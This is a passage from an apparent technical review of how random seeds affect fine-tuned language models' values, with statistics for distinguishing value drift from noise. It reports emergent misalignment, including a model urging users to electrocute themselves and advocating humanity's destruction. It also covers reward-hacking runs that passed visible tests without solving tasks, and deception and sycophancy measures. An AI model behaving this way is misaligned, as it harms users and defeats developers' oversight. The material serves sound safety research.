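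Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise varied with the seed. The widest gap was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Random sampling of answers probably accounts for part of this gap, but with 440 requests it would give each score a standard error of at most 2 points, and five such scores would typically span less than 5 points. Taken at face value, a range of 9 points over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 4 and a noise floor of about 11. A typical floor would be lower, since this was the widest gap among many.

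Variation of this size can hide smaller effects. Llama's average harmfulness was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges of the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single seed might have concluded otherwise. Earlier studies disagreed about whether more passes through the data make a model more or less harmful. In these runs, average harmfulness rose or stayed level with more passes. Run-to-run variation may explain some of the disagreement, although the earlier studies also used different data.

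The content of the training answers had a much clearer effect. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the original Llama's answers to the same questions, again with five seeds, harmfulness rose only slightly.

### Stereotyped answers in a Korean model

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples of short Korean answers without lists or headings, none of which concerned bias. The bias test had 8,139 questions about people in social situations, each with too little information to answer, so the right response was always "unknown". The original model gave some other answer 18.6% of the time.

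With three seeds, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points. The spread between seeds, 0.68 points, is larger than the smallest rise. Measurement noise can't explain this spread, because testing one model twice in the same session changed the figure by only 0.01 points. However, the questions come from 264 templates, and once Han allowed for this clustering, only the first run's rise was distinguishable from zero.

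Stereotyped answers rose in all three short-answer runs, but this is weak evidence by itself because it would happen one time in eight if rises and falls were equally likely. Han's three comparison runs, which used the same prompts with the original long answers, strengthen it. Their stereotyped answers fell by 1.17, 1.30 and 1.28 points. The average gap between the short-answer and long-answer runs was 2.07 points, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 3.22. So the form of the training answers does seem to determine the direction of the change, though a single run gives a poor estimate of its size.

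We should expect this combination when the average effect is about twice the standard deviation between runs. If runs follow a bell curve, about 98% of them will show an effect in the same direction as the average, but the size will range from almost nothing to double the average. The three short-answer runs are close to this case, with an average of 0.82 points and a standard deviation of 0.37.

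With another of Han's recipes, even the direction of the change wasn't reproducible. Its training answers were short but kept the original hedges and clarifying questions. The table shows how much each recipe changed the share of ambiguous questions that the model answered.

| Training answers | Change with each seed (points) | Implied noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | 0.3 |
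| Short, rewritten | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | 1.3 |
| Short, with hedges kept | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | 5.9 |

The model, the test and the amount of training data were the same in each row. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise floor, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. A developer who applied the first recipe's noise floor to the third would mistake ordinary variation for value drift.

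The bias score also mixes two dispositions. If $A$ is the share of ambiguous questions a model answers and $L$ is the share of those answers that are stereotyped, the score is $S = A \times L$, and a change in it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 refer to the model before and after training. In the short-answer runs, the first part was 1.15, 0.39 and 0.56 points and the second was 0.09, 0.17 and 0.10. The seeds therefore differed much more in how readily the model answered than in how stereotyped its answers were. Han cautions that the second part compares answers to different sets of questions, so it doesn't show that the model's underlying preference for stereotypes stayed the same. But a developer who saw only the total could mistake a greater willingness to guess for a stronger prejudice.

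### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic side effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training domain. The bad content must also lie outside that domain, and the change must not come from a loss of ability. For example, a model doesn't qualify if it is trained on bad medical advice and then gives more of it.

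Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity in answer to unrelated questions. Versions trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

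Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, mostly with two seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one in the six models with the most notable results.

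| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 |

They call the effect consistent in the first two models, where it was statistically significant with both seeds, and inconsistent in the next three, where it was significant with only one. That classification overstates how much the seeds differ. Llama-3.1-70B barely missed significance with its first seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of around one point, so the two seeds' results of 1.34 and 2.29 are compatible. The seeds disagree most clearly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. Its two results differ by about 2.8 standard errors, though with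 eleven pairs, one might differ this much by chance.

The eleven pairs also give a rough noise floor. The pooled standard deviation between seeds is 0.53, and each value is already a difference between two trained models, so the floor is $1.96 \times 0.53$, or about one point. DeepSeek-V3.1 is far above it with both seeds, while Qwen3-235B is right at it. Pooling assumes that all the models vary equally, which Han's recipes give reason to doubt, and Qwen3-235B's two results are only 0.19 apart.

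The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who found step 24 safe in a trial run could have retrained the model with the other seed, stopped at the same step and released a misaligned model.

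On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the seed affected whether truthfulness fell before the model learned the coding task. With its first seed, Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful around step 12, before it had made measurable progress on the task. With its second seed, truthfulness was still unaffected at step 32, when the model had learned 93% of the task. Yet the first seed was the one that showed no significant misalignment on the broader test. A stopping point that is safe for one disposition in one run may therefore not be safe for another disposition or another run.

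The effect was much more consistent when the training data was closer to the test. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 models, though partly because the alignment test includes questions about safety and harm.

Small changes in the data can have unexpectedly large effects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 sound examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when the risky advice returned. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Someone comparing a model's training recipe with its predecessor's could easily overlook a change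 in answer length.

Comparisons with a single model per dataset are harder to interpret. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers were misaligned after medical training, 27.3% after sports and 34.5% after finance. The finance rate is about seven points higher than the other two, which could be due to the data or to run-to-run variation.

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training each of the 104 combinations of eight models and 13 datasets once. They acknowledge that their 95% intervals therefore leave out variation between training seeds. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible outcome. The most susceptible model averaged 0.565 across the datasets and the least susceptible 0.001, a gap that reruns would be unlikely to close. The middle of the ranking is less certain. Gemma-3-4B (0.217) and Qwen3-32B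 (0.197) count as different because their intervals don't overlap. If run effects are independent across the 13 datasets, the noise floor for such averages is $2.8\,\sigma_b/\sqrt{13}$, so the gap of 0.020 between these two models would exceed it only if $\sigma_b$, the standard deviation between runs, were below 0.026.

For almost every misaligned model, they also trained a harmless control with the same seed, and they argue that the difference within a pair therefore can't come from training randomness. This probably claims too much. The two models in a pair learn from different answers, so their weights diverge from the first step, and even tiny early differences can grow. Sharing a seed may cancel some of the run effect, but not necessarily all of it.

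### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the visible tests but doesn't solve the problem. Because of the feedback loop in reinforcement learning, finding such a trick early by chance could greatly affect how a training run turns out.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports results for ten seeds at each of two values of a training setting, λ. With λ at 0, seven runs ended up hacking, passing 90% to 100% of the visible tests but only 1.7% on the full set. Two runs collapsed and passed nothing, and one stayed honest but solved almost nothing. With λ at 10, two runs ended up hacking, one collapsed and seven stayed honest, passing 23% to 45% on the full set.

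If a developer had trained only one model at each setting, these shares imply a 56% chance that only the first would hack, a 38% chance that both or neither would, and a 6% chance that only the second would. Even with all 20 runs, an exact test comparing seven hacking runs with two gives p = 0.07.

That count treats a collapsed run as one that didn't hack, but an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) points out about its own small experiments. Leaving out the three collapsed runs lowers the p-value to about 0.015. The labels can also exaggerate the contrast between runs. With λ at 10, a run with a 25-point gap between visible and full tests counts as honest, while one with a 33-point gap counts as hacking. With λ at 0, the groups are clearly separate, since every gap is below 10 points or above 88.

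Repetition on this scale is not yet standard. The MONA experiments mostly used a single seed, and their write-up lists the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap. *SimHack* (2026) used ten seeds per model in a setting where the model can hard-code the answers to visible examples. It recorded each run step by step, so researchers can study when hacking starts as well as whether it does. None of these results provides a noise floor for sycophancy or deception, because those behaviours depend on different rewards and opportunities.

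### Steady and unsteady traits in the same runs

The Greek fine-tuning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how differently several traits can respond to the same change of seed.

| Trait | Results with three seeds | Implied noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2%, 68.7%, 76.4% | 12 points |
| Score on logic questions | 56.2%, 35.6%, 54.0% | 31 points |
| Answers not in the requested format | 10%, 41%, 3% | 56 points |
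| Length of the reasoning | 132, 148, 152 words | 29 words |
| Share of the reasoning in Greek | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | about 0 |

These floors are as rough as any that rest on three runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the language and length of the reasoning as stable. They note that the language result is at its maximum, which leaves little room for variation, and consider length the better evidence. Length varied by about 7% of its average, slightly more than accuracy, which varied by about 6%. Length is still reliable because the effect on it was so large. Typical reasoning fell from 1,010 words in the original model to about 150 in a fine-tuned model, a drop some 30 times the noise floor. The accuracy effects were all below their own noise floor.

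Whether a trait is stable enough to compare depends on the size of the expected change as well as the spread between runs. A developer could tell from one run that this recipe shortens the reasoning, but would need many runs to tell whether it improves accuracy by three points.

The logic scores also show a shift like Han's. In one recipe, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model labeled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model labeled them "unknown" instead. Its results on the other kinds of statement barely changed. The threshold between answering and abstaining may be especially sensitive to the seed, which would also fit how widely lost abstentions varied between retrained models in *What the Abstention Option Measures*. If so, honesty tests that reward abstaining will need to allow for a high noise floor.

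Each disposition therefore needs its own noise floor. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original GPT-4o experiment, the model trained on insecure code scored 23 points worse on a deception test than the one trained on secure code, but its refusal rate for harmful requests was less than one point lower. A developer with a precise noise floor for refusals but none for deception would have seen almost nothing wrong.

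## Predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon set

Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different prompts. A developer who compares only rates will miss this difference, even with a separate noise floor for each disposition. Statisticians have developed measures of such disagreement, mainly for programs that predict crime or unpaid loans, where a person's treatment can depend on which of several equally accurate models an agency happened to install.

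### Models within a tolerance of the best

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models have about the same error. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. For example, a statistician who wants to predict an outcome from 5 of 30 available variables has about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Usually many of these choices come within 1% of the lowest error, and each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

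Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal definition:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the loss, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model. The Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$ contains every model in $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance $\epsilon$ depends on the application. For an assistant, the reference could be its predecessor, and the tolerance could be half a point on a set of benchmarks.

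Fisher and colleagues then studied how much a model's reliance on a variable such as race can vary within the set, by computing the lowest and highest reliance among all models that predict well. Their approach extends to other properties, so one could in principle compute the lowest and highest rate of deception among all models as capable as the predecessor. But they describe computing even the range of reliance as an open problem for neural networks.

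### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, count conflicting predictions in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the baseline model $h_0$. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with it:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)] \qquad\quad \delta = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

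The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Their small example shows how much the two measures can differ. It has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and the right answer is yes when exactly one of two features is present. A linear classifier can get at most three of the groups right, and there are four ways to do this, each with a different group wrong. Any two of these classifiers disagree on two groups, so the discrepancy is 50%. At least two of the four disagree on every case, so the ambiguity is 100%.

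They applied both measures to eight datasets on whether people in the US justice system would be rearrested or miss a court date. For each person, they used a solver to find the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction. If that classifier's error was within one percentage point of the baseline's, the person's prediction was ambiguous. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. In one dataset from Broward County, Florida, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%, so a model slightly less accurate than the best would have changed the prediction for about one person in six.

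Ambiguous predictions can be more common in some groups than in others. When the outcome was rearrest for a violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans had ambiguous predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

Accuracy limits the discrepancy. When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreements can't exceed the sum of their errors:

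$$\delta \le 2\,\hat R(h_0) + \epsilon$$

Here $\hat R(h_0)$ is the baseline's error rate. For the Florida data, an error rate of 32.7% and a tolerance of 1% give a limit of 66.4%, far above the observed 17%. With the same tolerance, a baseline with a 2% error rate would have a limit of 5%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in medical models, where higher capacity reduced conflicting predictions by improving accuracy. But the limit applies only to the cases used to calculate the error rate.

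### Churn between model versions

Companies that update their models regularly have their own word for such disagreement. Predictive churn is the share of cases on which the old and new models give different predictions:

$$C(h_A, h_B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h_A(x_i) \ne h_B(x_i)]$$

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) treats churn and predictive multiplicity as the same phenomenon. On this view, discrepancy is the largest churn that could result from replacing the baseline with another good model.

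Churn can be much larger than the change in the average. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 90% accurate model replaced by a 91% accurate one. Churn is 1% if the new model only corrects old errors, and 19% if the two models make entirely separate errors. In the refusal example, churn was 12% and the averages differed by three points, although with one answer per prompt much of that churn would be sampling noise.

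Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tested whether reruns of the old model can predict which cases an update will change. They trained networks on income, credit and mortgage data. To simulate a small update, they compared an old model trained on 95% of the data with a new one trained on all of it. To simulate a large update, they trained the old model on only half the data. They retrained the old model repeatedly and noted the cases on which its reruns disagreed.

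Those unstable cases included 73% to 91% of the cases that changed in a small update and 44% to 68% of those that changed in a large one. In the income data, one type of network was unstable on only 4.7% of cases, yet these included 58% of the changes from the large update. So chance variation and modest updates tend to affect the same borderline cases. When an update adds a lot of new information, more of its changes occur in other cases.

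### Churn in language models

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured disagreement between RoBERTa models fine-tuned with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was under half a percentage point, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Across the classification tasks, agreement ranged from 98% on film-review sentiment to about 68% on questions of cause and effect. They acknowledge that five seeds of one older model are a small basis for general conclusions.

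*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of language models by having them judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements wrong. So for every 100 judgements Llama 3 got right, Llama 3.1 got about 93 of the same ones right and about 26 others that Llama 3 had got wrong. A different prompt gave much higher losses in nearly all model families, so churn depends on the test as well as on the models.

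*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a negative flip as a question that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. It counts negative flips as a share of the questions the old model got right. Each model gives only its most probable answer, so the flips are reproducible, but they may overstate small shifts in probability.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) measures ambiguity in a single language model by varying the prompt format instead of the model. The paper restricts the measure to multiple-choice questions because extending it to free-form answers is not straightforward. Most value-relevant behaviour appears in free-form answers, so a developer has to sort these into categories such as "admits the mistake" and "hides it" before applying the measure, and this sorting is subject to all the problems of graders.

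A comparison of values needs both reruns and a successor model, and none of these studies has both. Zhou and colleagues did not include a successor. The version studies can't show how much of the churn chance alone would have produced, because they had no reruns.

### One hundred value-relevant prompts

Suppose a tester gives a predecessor model 100 prompts where its values could affect the answer, such as requests to cover up an error. The model answers each prompt 20 times, and the tester records what it usually does. The developer then uses the predecessor's recipe to train four more models, and the tester repeats the test on those four models and on the successor.

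The reruns disagree with the predecessor on 8, 9, 11 and 12 prompts. These disagreements cover 25 different prompts, so among these reruns the discrepancy is 12% and the ambiguity is 25%. The successor disagrees with the predecessor on 14 prompts.

A count of 14 disagreements is not unusual in itself. The four reruns average 10, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the counts follow a bell curve, the 95% range for another rerun is 3.5 to 16.5.

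Where the disagreements fall is more revealing. Ten of the successor's 14 are on prompts where no rerun ever differed from the predecessor. For comparison, the tester can count how many prompts each rerun changed that the other three left alone. The four reruns have 40 disagreements on 25 prompts, so at least 10 and at most 20 of those prompts must belong to a single rerun. Say the counts are these:

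| Model | Prompts that differ from the predecessor | Of these, prompts where no other rerun differs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Rerun 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Rerun 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Rerun 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Successor | 14 | 10 |

A rerun typically adds three or four new prompts, and the successor adds ten. The comparison even slightly favours the successor, because its prompts count as new only if none of the four reruns affected them.

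The reruns' changes cluster on the same prompts, but the successor's changes are spread almost as if at random. Of its 14 changes, 10 fall among the 75 prompts, out of 100, that no rerun changed. Picking 14 prompts at random would put 10.5 there on average. The other 4 changes, or 29%, fall on prompts where the reruns were unstable. That share is lower than any Watson-Daniels and colleagues found, even for large updates, though their networks and data were very different.

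This is a reason to suspect that something other than chance changed the successor, so the tester should read the ten prompts. If eight of them are about admitting mistakes to a user, a change in honesty would explain the pattern better than unrelated quirks would. Chang and colleagues identified a pretraining run from its refusals, which also suggests that the pattern of answers contains information that the overall rate lacks.

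### What four reruns cannot rule out

There is only weak evidence that a prompt is stable if none of the four reruns changed its answer. If half of all reruns would change the answer, there is still a 6% chance that none of the four would. If a tenth of them would, the chance is 66%. So the 75 prompts whose answers didn't change must include some whose answers would change in a fifth or sixth rerun. The table accounts for this as long as the fifth rerun resembles the first four.

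The successor's ten new prompts may not reflect anything beyond run-to-run variability. If prompts changed independently of one another, a rerun that adds 3.5 new prompts on average would add ten or more less than 1% of the time. But if a fifth of a recipe's runs fall into a distinct group that changes many related prompts at once, four reruns would all miss that group 41% of the time. Without assuming independence, we can say only that the successor ranked highest of five models, which would happen one time in five if it were just another rerun.

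The predecessor is also a single run and may be atypical. If all four reruns disagree with it on the same prompt, its answer is probably a quirk of that run. A successor that also disagrees with it there is probably just giving the answer that the recipe usually produces.

The changed answers on the ten prompts also do not prove that the new recipe is responsible. The successor's recipe may be unstable on different prompts from the predecessor's, and this run may have differed on them by chance. If a second run of the successor's recipe also changes the answers to most of the same ten prompts, the recipe is probably the cause.

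### Typical models and possible models

The worked example measures ambiguity among reruns, while Marx and colleagues measured it over every linear classifier within the tolerance. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) describes training as a process that defines a probability distribution over the Rashomon set, from which the deployed model is usually a single draw. Repeating the training shows what typical draws look like, but the set can also include models that ordinary training would almost never produce.

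A deliberate search can find such models. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) gives a method for neural networks called adversarial weight perturbation:

1. Take a trained model, one case, and the answer one would like the model to give.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that makes this answer more probable.
3. Measure the loss on the whole dataset, and repeat the shift until the loss exceeds the original by more than $\epsilon$.
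4. Record how far the prediction moved, then start again from the original model with another answer or another case.

In the Florida data, this moved the risk score of one 58-year-old with two prior offences anywhere between 0.22 and 0.89.

Searching generally gives a wider range than ordinary training. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 linear models to the Florida data in the usual way, varying only the penalties on large weights. Ambiguity was 10% among these models, compared with 44% in the full search, and discrepancy was 7%, compared with 17%. They conclude that a convenient pool of models can reveal conflicting predictions but can't prove that there are none. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) makes the more general point that any estimate from a finite sample of models understates the multiplicity of the whole set.

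*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a better result for small samples. A small pool of models came close to the ambiguity of a set of about two million decision trees, but the pool had to cover all the important sources of variation, including the training data as well as the model's parameters. Reruns that differ only in their seed don't meet that condition, and decision trees are much simpler than language models.

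For language models, the full Rashomon set may be too large to be informative. George and colleagues note that it is often trivial to make a model that performs almost identically to another except on one individual. Similarly, a developer could probably change an assistant's answer to a single prompt by briefly fine-tuning it on that prompt, without visibly affecting its benchmark scores. If that works for nearly any prompt, the ambiguity over all equally good models is close to 100% for any training recipe.

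Retraining is therefore the better basis for comparing a predecessor with its successor. The developer wants to know whether chance in ordinary training could explain the difference, and models that only a deliberate search would find are irrelevant to that question. If the noise floor were the range found by search, almost no successor would fall outside it. Value drift would often produce a model that a search would find but reruns would not. For example, if a new reward signal favours flattery, reinforcement learning pushes the weights towards flattering answers much as the search pushes them towards a chosen prediction, and benchmark scores may not fall.

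A search is useful for other purposes. If it finds a dishonest model that scores as well as the predecessor, the developer knows that good scores don't guarantee honesty. A search can also find better models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches of the Rashomon set for less discriminatory models, and a developer could search for a more honest assistant in the same way. If a thorough search can't reproduce the successor's behaviour without losing performance, luck is a very poor explanation for that behaviour, but a failed search of a large network is seldom thorough.

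### What "equally good" leaves out

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines models as equally good if they perform similarly on a chosen metric, so the Rashomon set depends on the metric. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that ambiguity and discrepancy vary considerably depending on whether "near-optimal" is judged by the loss, by how well a model ranks people by risk, or by how well its probabilities match the actual frequencies.

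The objection is stronger for values. If one assistant lies to its users and another doesn't, most people wouldn't call them equally good, even if they write equally good code. Building a Rashomon set from coding scores means treating the difference between them as arbitrary. The limit on discrepancy also no longer applies, because answers to the value-relevant prompts don't count towards the error rate, so two models with perfect coding scores could disagree on all 100 prompts.

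Developers can narrow the set by adding tests of honesty and refusal to the performance measure. This removes models known to be worse, but it doesn't leave a single best one. When Marx and colleagues used fairness between ethnic groups to choose among their accurate Florida models, 102 were still within 1% of the best on that criterion. Adding the tests also makes the models in the set look more alike on whatever the tests cover, because the developer has excluded the ones that differ. Ambiguity on those prompts is then a weaker measure of how much training varies. Developers also can't add tests for values that nobody thought to measure.

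The alternative is to define the set by the recipe instead of by performance. George and colleagues do something similar when they study models produced by the same selection process, whatever their scores. They vary the training labels rather than the seed, but their reasoning also applies to varying the seed. If the procedure justified deploying one model, it would equally have justified deploying another. For a comparison of values, the relevant set is then every model the developer might have released by following the same recipe. This excludes any run the developer would have discarded, but includes a dishonest model if it would have passed the usual checks.

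This definition doesn't assume that the models in the set are equally good. The developer still has to judge each changed answer, which is easier with accuracy because each flip is either a correction or a new error. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks corrections and new errors separately because they can cancel out in the average. With values, somebody must first decide which direction of change is worse. If the successor admits mistakes on five prompts where the predecessor hid them, and hides mistakes on five where the predecessor admitted them, its honesty rate is unchanged, but users with one of the last five problems now get a dishonest answer instead of an honest one.

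## How large a difference must be to indicate value drift

A refusal rate or an honesty rate is one number per model, so a developer can set a threshold, in percentage points, for how much a successor's rate must differ before random variation in training becomes a poor explanation. The threshold depends on $s$, the standard deviation of the rate across models trained in separate runs of the same recipe. This includes both run effects ($\sigma_b$) and measurement noise ($\sigma_e$), so $s^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$.

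### Two single models

If the developer knows $s$, the noise floor for two single models is $2.77s$. The refusal experiment by Chang and colleagues gives one of the few values of $s$ for a disposition that matters for safety. A single model's refusal rate typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its pretraining data, which puts the noise floor at about 9.5 points. If a successor refused harmful requests 6 points less often than its predecessor, the drop would be within the noise, since two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time.

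Averaging over several runs of each recipe lowers the threshold. With $n_B$ base models per recipe and $n_P$ post-training seeds on each, the squared standard error of a recipe's average is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}$$

Chang and colleagues estimate $\sigma_B$, the spread due to the base model, at 2.7 points and $\sigma_P$, the spread due to post-training and sampled answers, at 2.1 points.

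| Runs of each recipe | Standard error (points) | Threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 base model, 1 post-training seed | 3.44 | 9.5 |
| 1 base model, 4 post-training seeds | 2.93 | 8.1 |
| 2 base models, 1 seed each | 2.43 | 6.7 |
| 3 base models, 1 seed each | 1.99 | 5.5 |
| 12 base models, 1 seed each | about 1.0 | about 2.8 |

With fewer than eight base models, no number of post-training seeds would bring the standard error down to 1 point.

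These thresholds assume that run effects follow a bell curve, that both recipes vary equally, and that predecessor and successor have separate base models. If they shared a base model and its effect cancelled completely, only the 2.1 points from post-training would remain and the first threshold would fall to 5.8. The threshold also depends on the prompts, and is 12.5 for harmless requests, where a single model's standard error was 4.51 points. The 3.44-point figure is an estimate pooled over 25 datasets, and its 95% interval of 2.96 to 3.88 puts the threshold between 8.2 and 10.8.

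The bell curve seems to fit these models fairly well. It predicts that comparing one model per dataset will rank two datasets in the wrong order 25.7% of the time, and the observed rate was 23.4%.

A threshold like this limits false alarms but misses a lot of real drift. The datasets' true averages had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so two datasets typically differed by about 5 points. With one model trained on each dataset, only about one comparison in six would show a difference above 9.5 points, although nearly all the datasets truly differ. Even if the true drift were exactly 9.5 points, the measured difference would exceed the threshold only half the time, because run effects are as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. For a 90% chance of detection, the drift would have to be $4.58s$, or nearly 16 points.

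To find smaller drifts, the developer needs more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for the number of runs per recipe that detects a difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability in a test at the 5% level:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For their Greek models, where $s$ is 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not do that many runs in either case. If $s$ is instead 3.44 points, as in Chang and colleagues' work, detecting a 3-point drift in refusals would take about 28 runs per recipe.

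### When the spread is an estimate

In practice, a developer has to estimate $s$ from a handful of reruns. Suppose the developer has $k$ models trained with the predecessor's recipe and compares one successor's score with their average score $\bar y$. The released predecessor can be one of the $k$, as long as the developer didn't choose it for its score.

If the successor's recipe has no effect, its score varies with variance $s^2$ and the average of the reruns varies with variance $s^2/k$. The difference therefore has variance $s^2(1 + 1/k)$. The developer then replaces $s$ with the estimate $\hat s$ from the $k$ runs, which is sometimes far too small, so very large ratios of difference to estimated spread occur more often than a bell curve would predict. Student's $t$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom describes how much more often, and the 95% threshold becomes

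$$T_k = t_{0.975,\,k-1}\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{k}}\;\hat s$$

For three reruns, $t$ is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, and their product is 4.97.

| Predecessor runs $k$ | $t$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | $15.6\,\hat s$ |
| 3 | 4.30 | $4.97\,\hat s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | $3.04\,\hat s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | $2.37\,\hat s$ |
| 20 | 2.09 | $2.14\,\hat s$ |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | $1.96\,\hat s$ |

The limit is $1.96s$ and not $2.77s$ because an average over very many reruns contains no luck of its own. Only the successor's remains.

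In the running example, the five predecessor runs had an average refusal rate of 12.3% and a standard deviation of 1.10 points. Suppose the successor still refuses 15% of the prompts when the tester collects four answers to each. The difference is 2.7 points, below the threshold of $3.04 \times 1.10 = 3.3$ points, so the developer can't rule out chance. Someone who treated the 1.10 as exact would have computed a threshold of 2.4 points and reported drift. If ten runs had given the same average and standard deviation, the threshold would have been 2.6 points, and the successor would just have exceeded it.

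Three reruns are of little use unless their scores happen to agree very closely. The three Greek runs give a threshold of about 22 points, so a new recipe would have to score below 52 or above 95 to stand out. By contrast, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains language models on mathematics without answer labels, reports a training-seed variation of 0.3 points over three runs. If that figure is a standard deviation, the threshold would be 1.5 points. A developer who used either threshold for the other measure would be wrong by a factor of about fifteen.

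The threshold also depends on how the developer divides the runs between the two recipes. With six runs, the threshold is $3.04\,\hat s$ if five use the predecessor's recipe and one uses the successor's. It falls to $2.27\,\hat s$ with three runs of each, if both recipes vary equally, and the developer can also check whether the successor's recipe varies more.

### Ranking the runs

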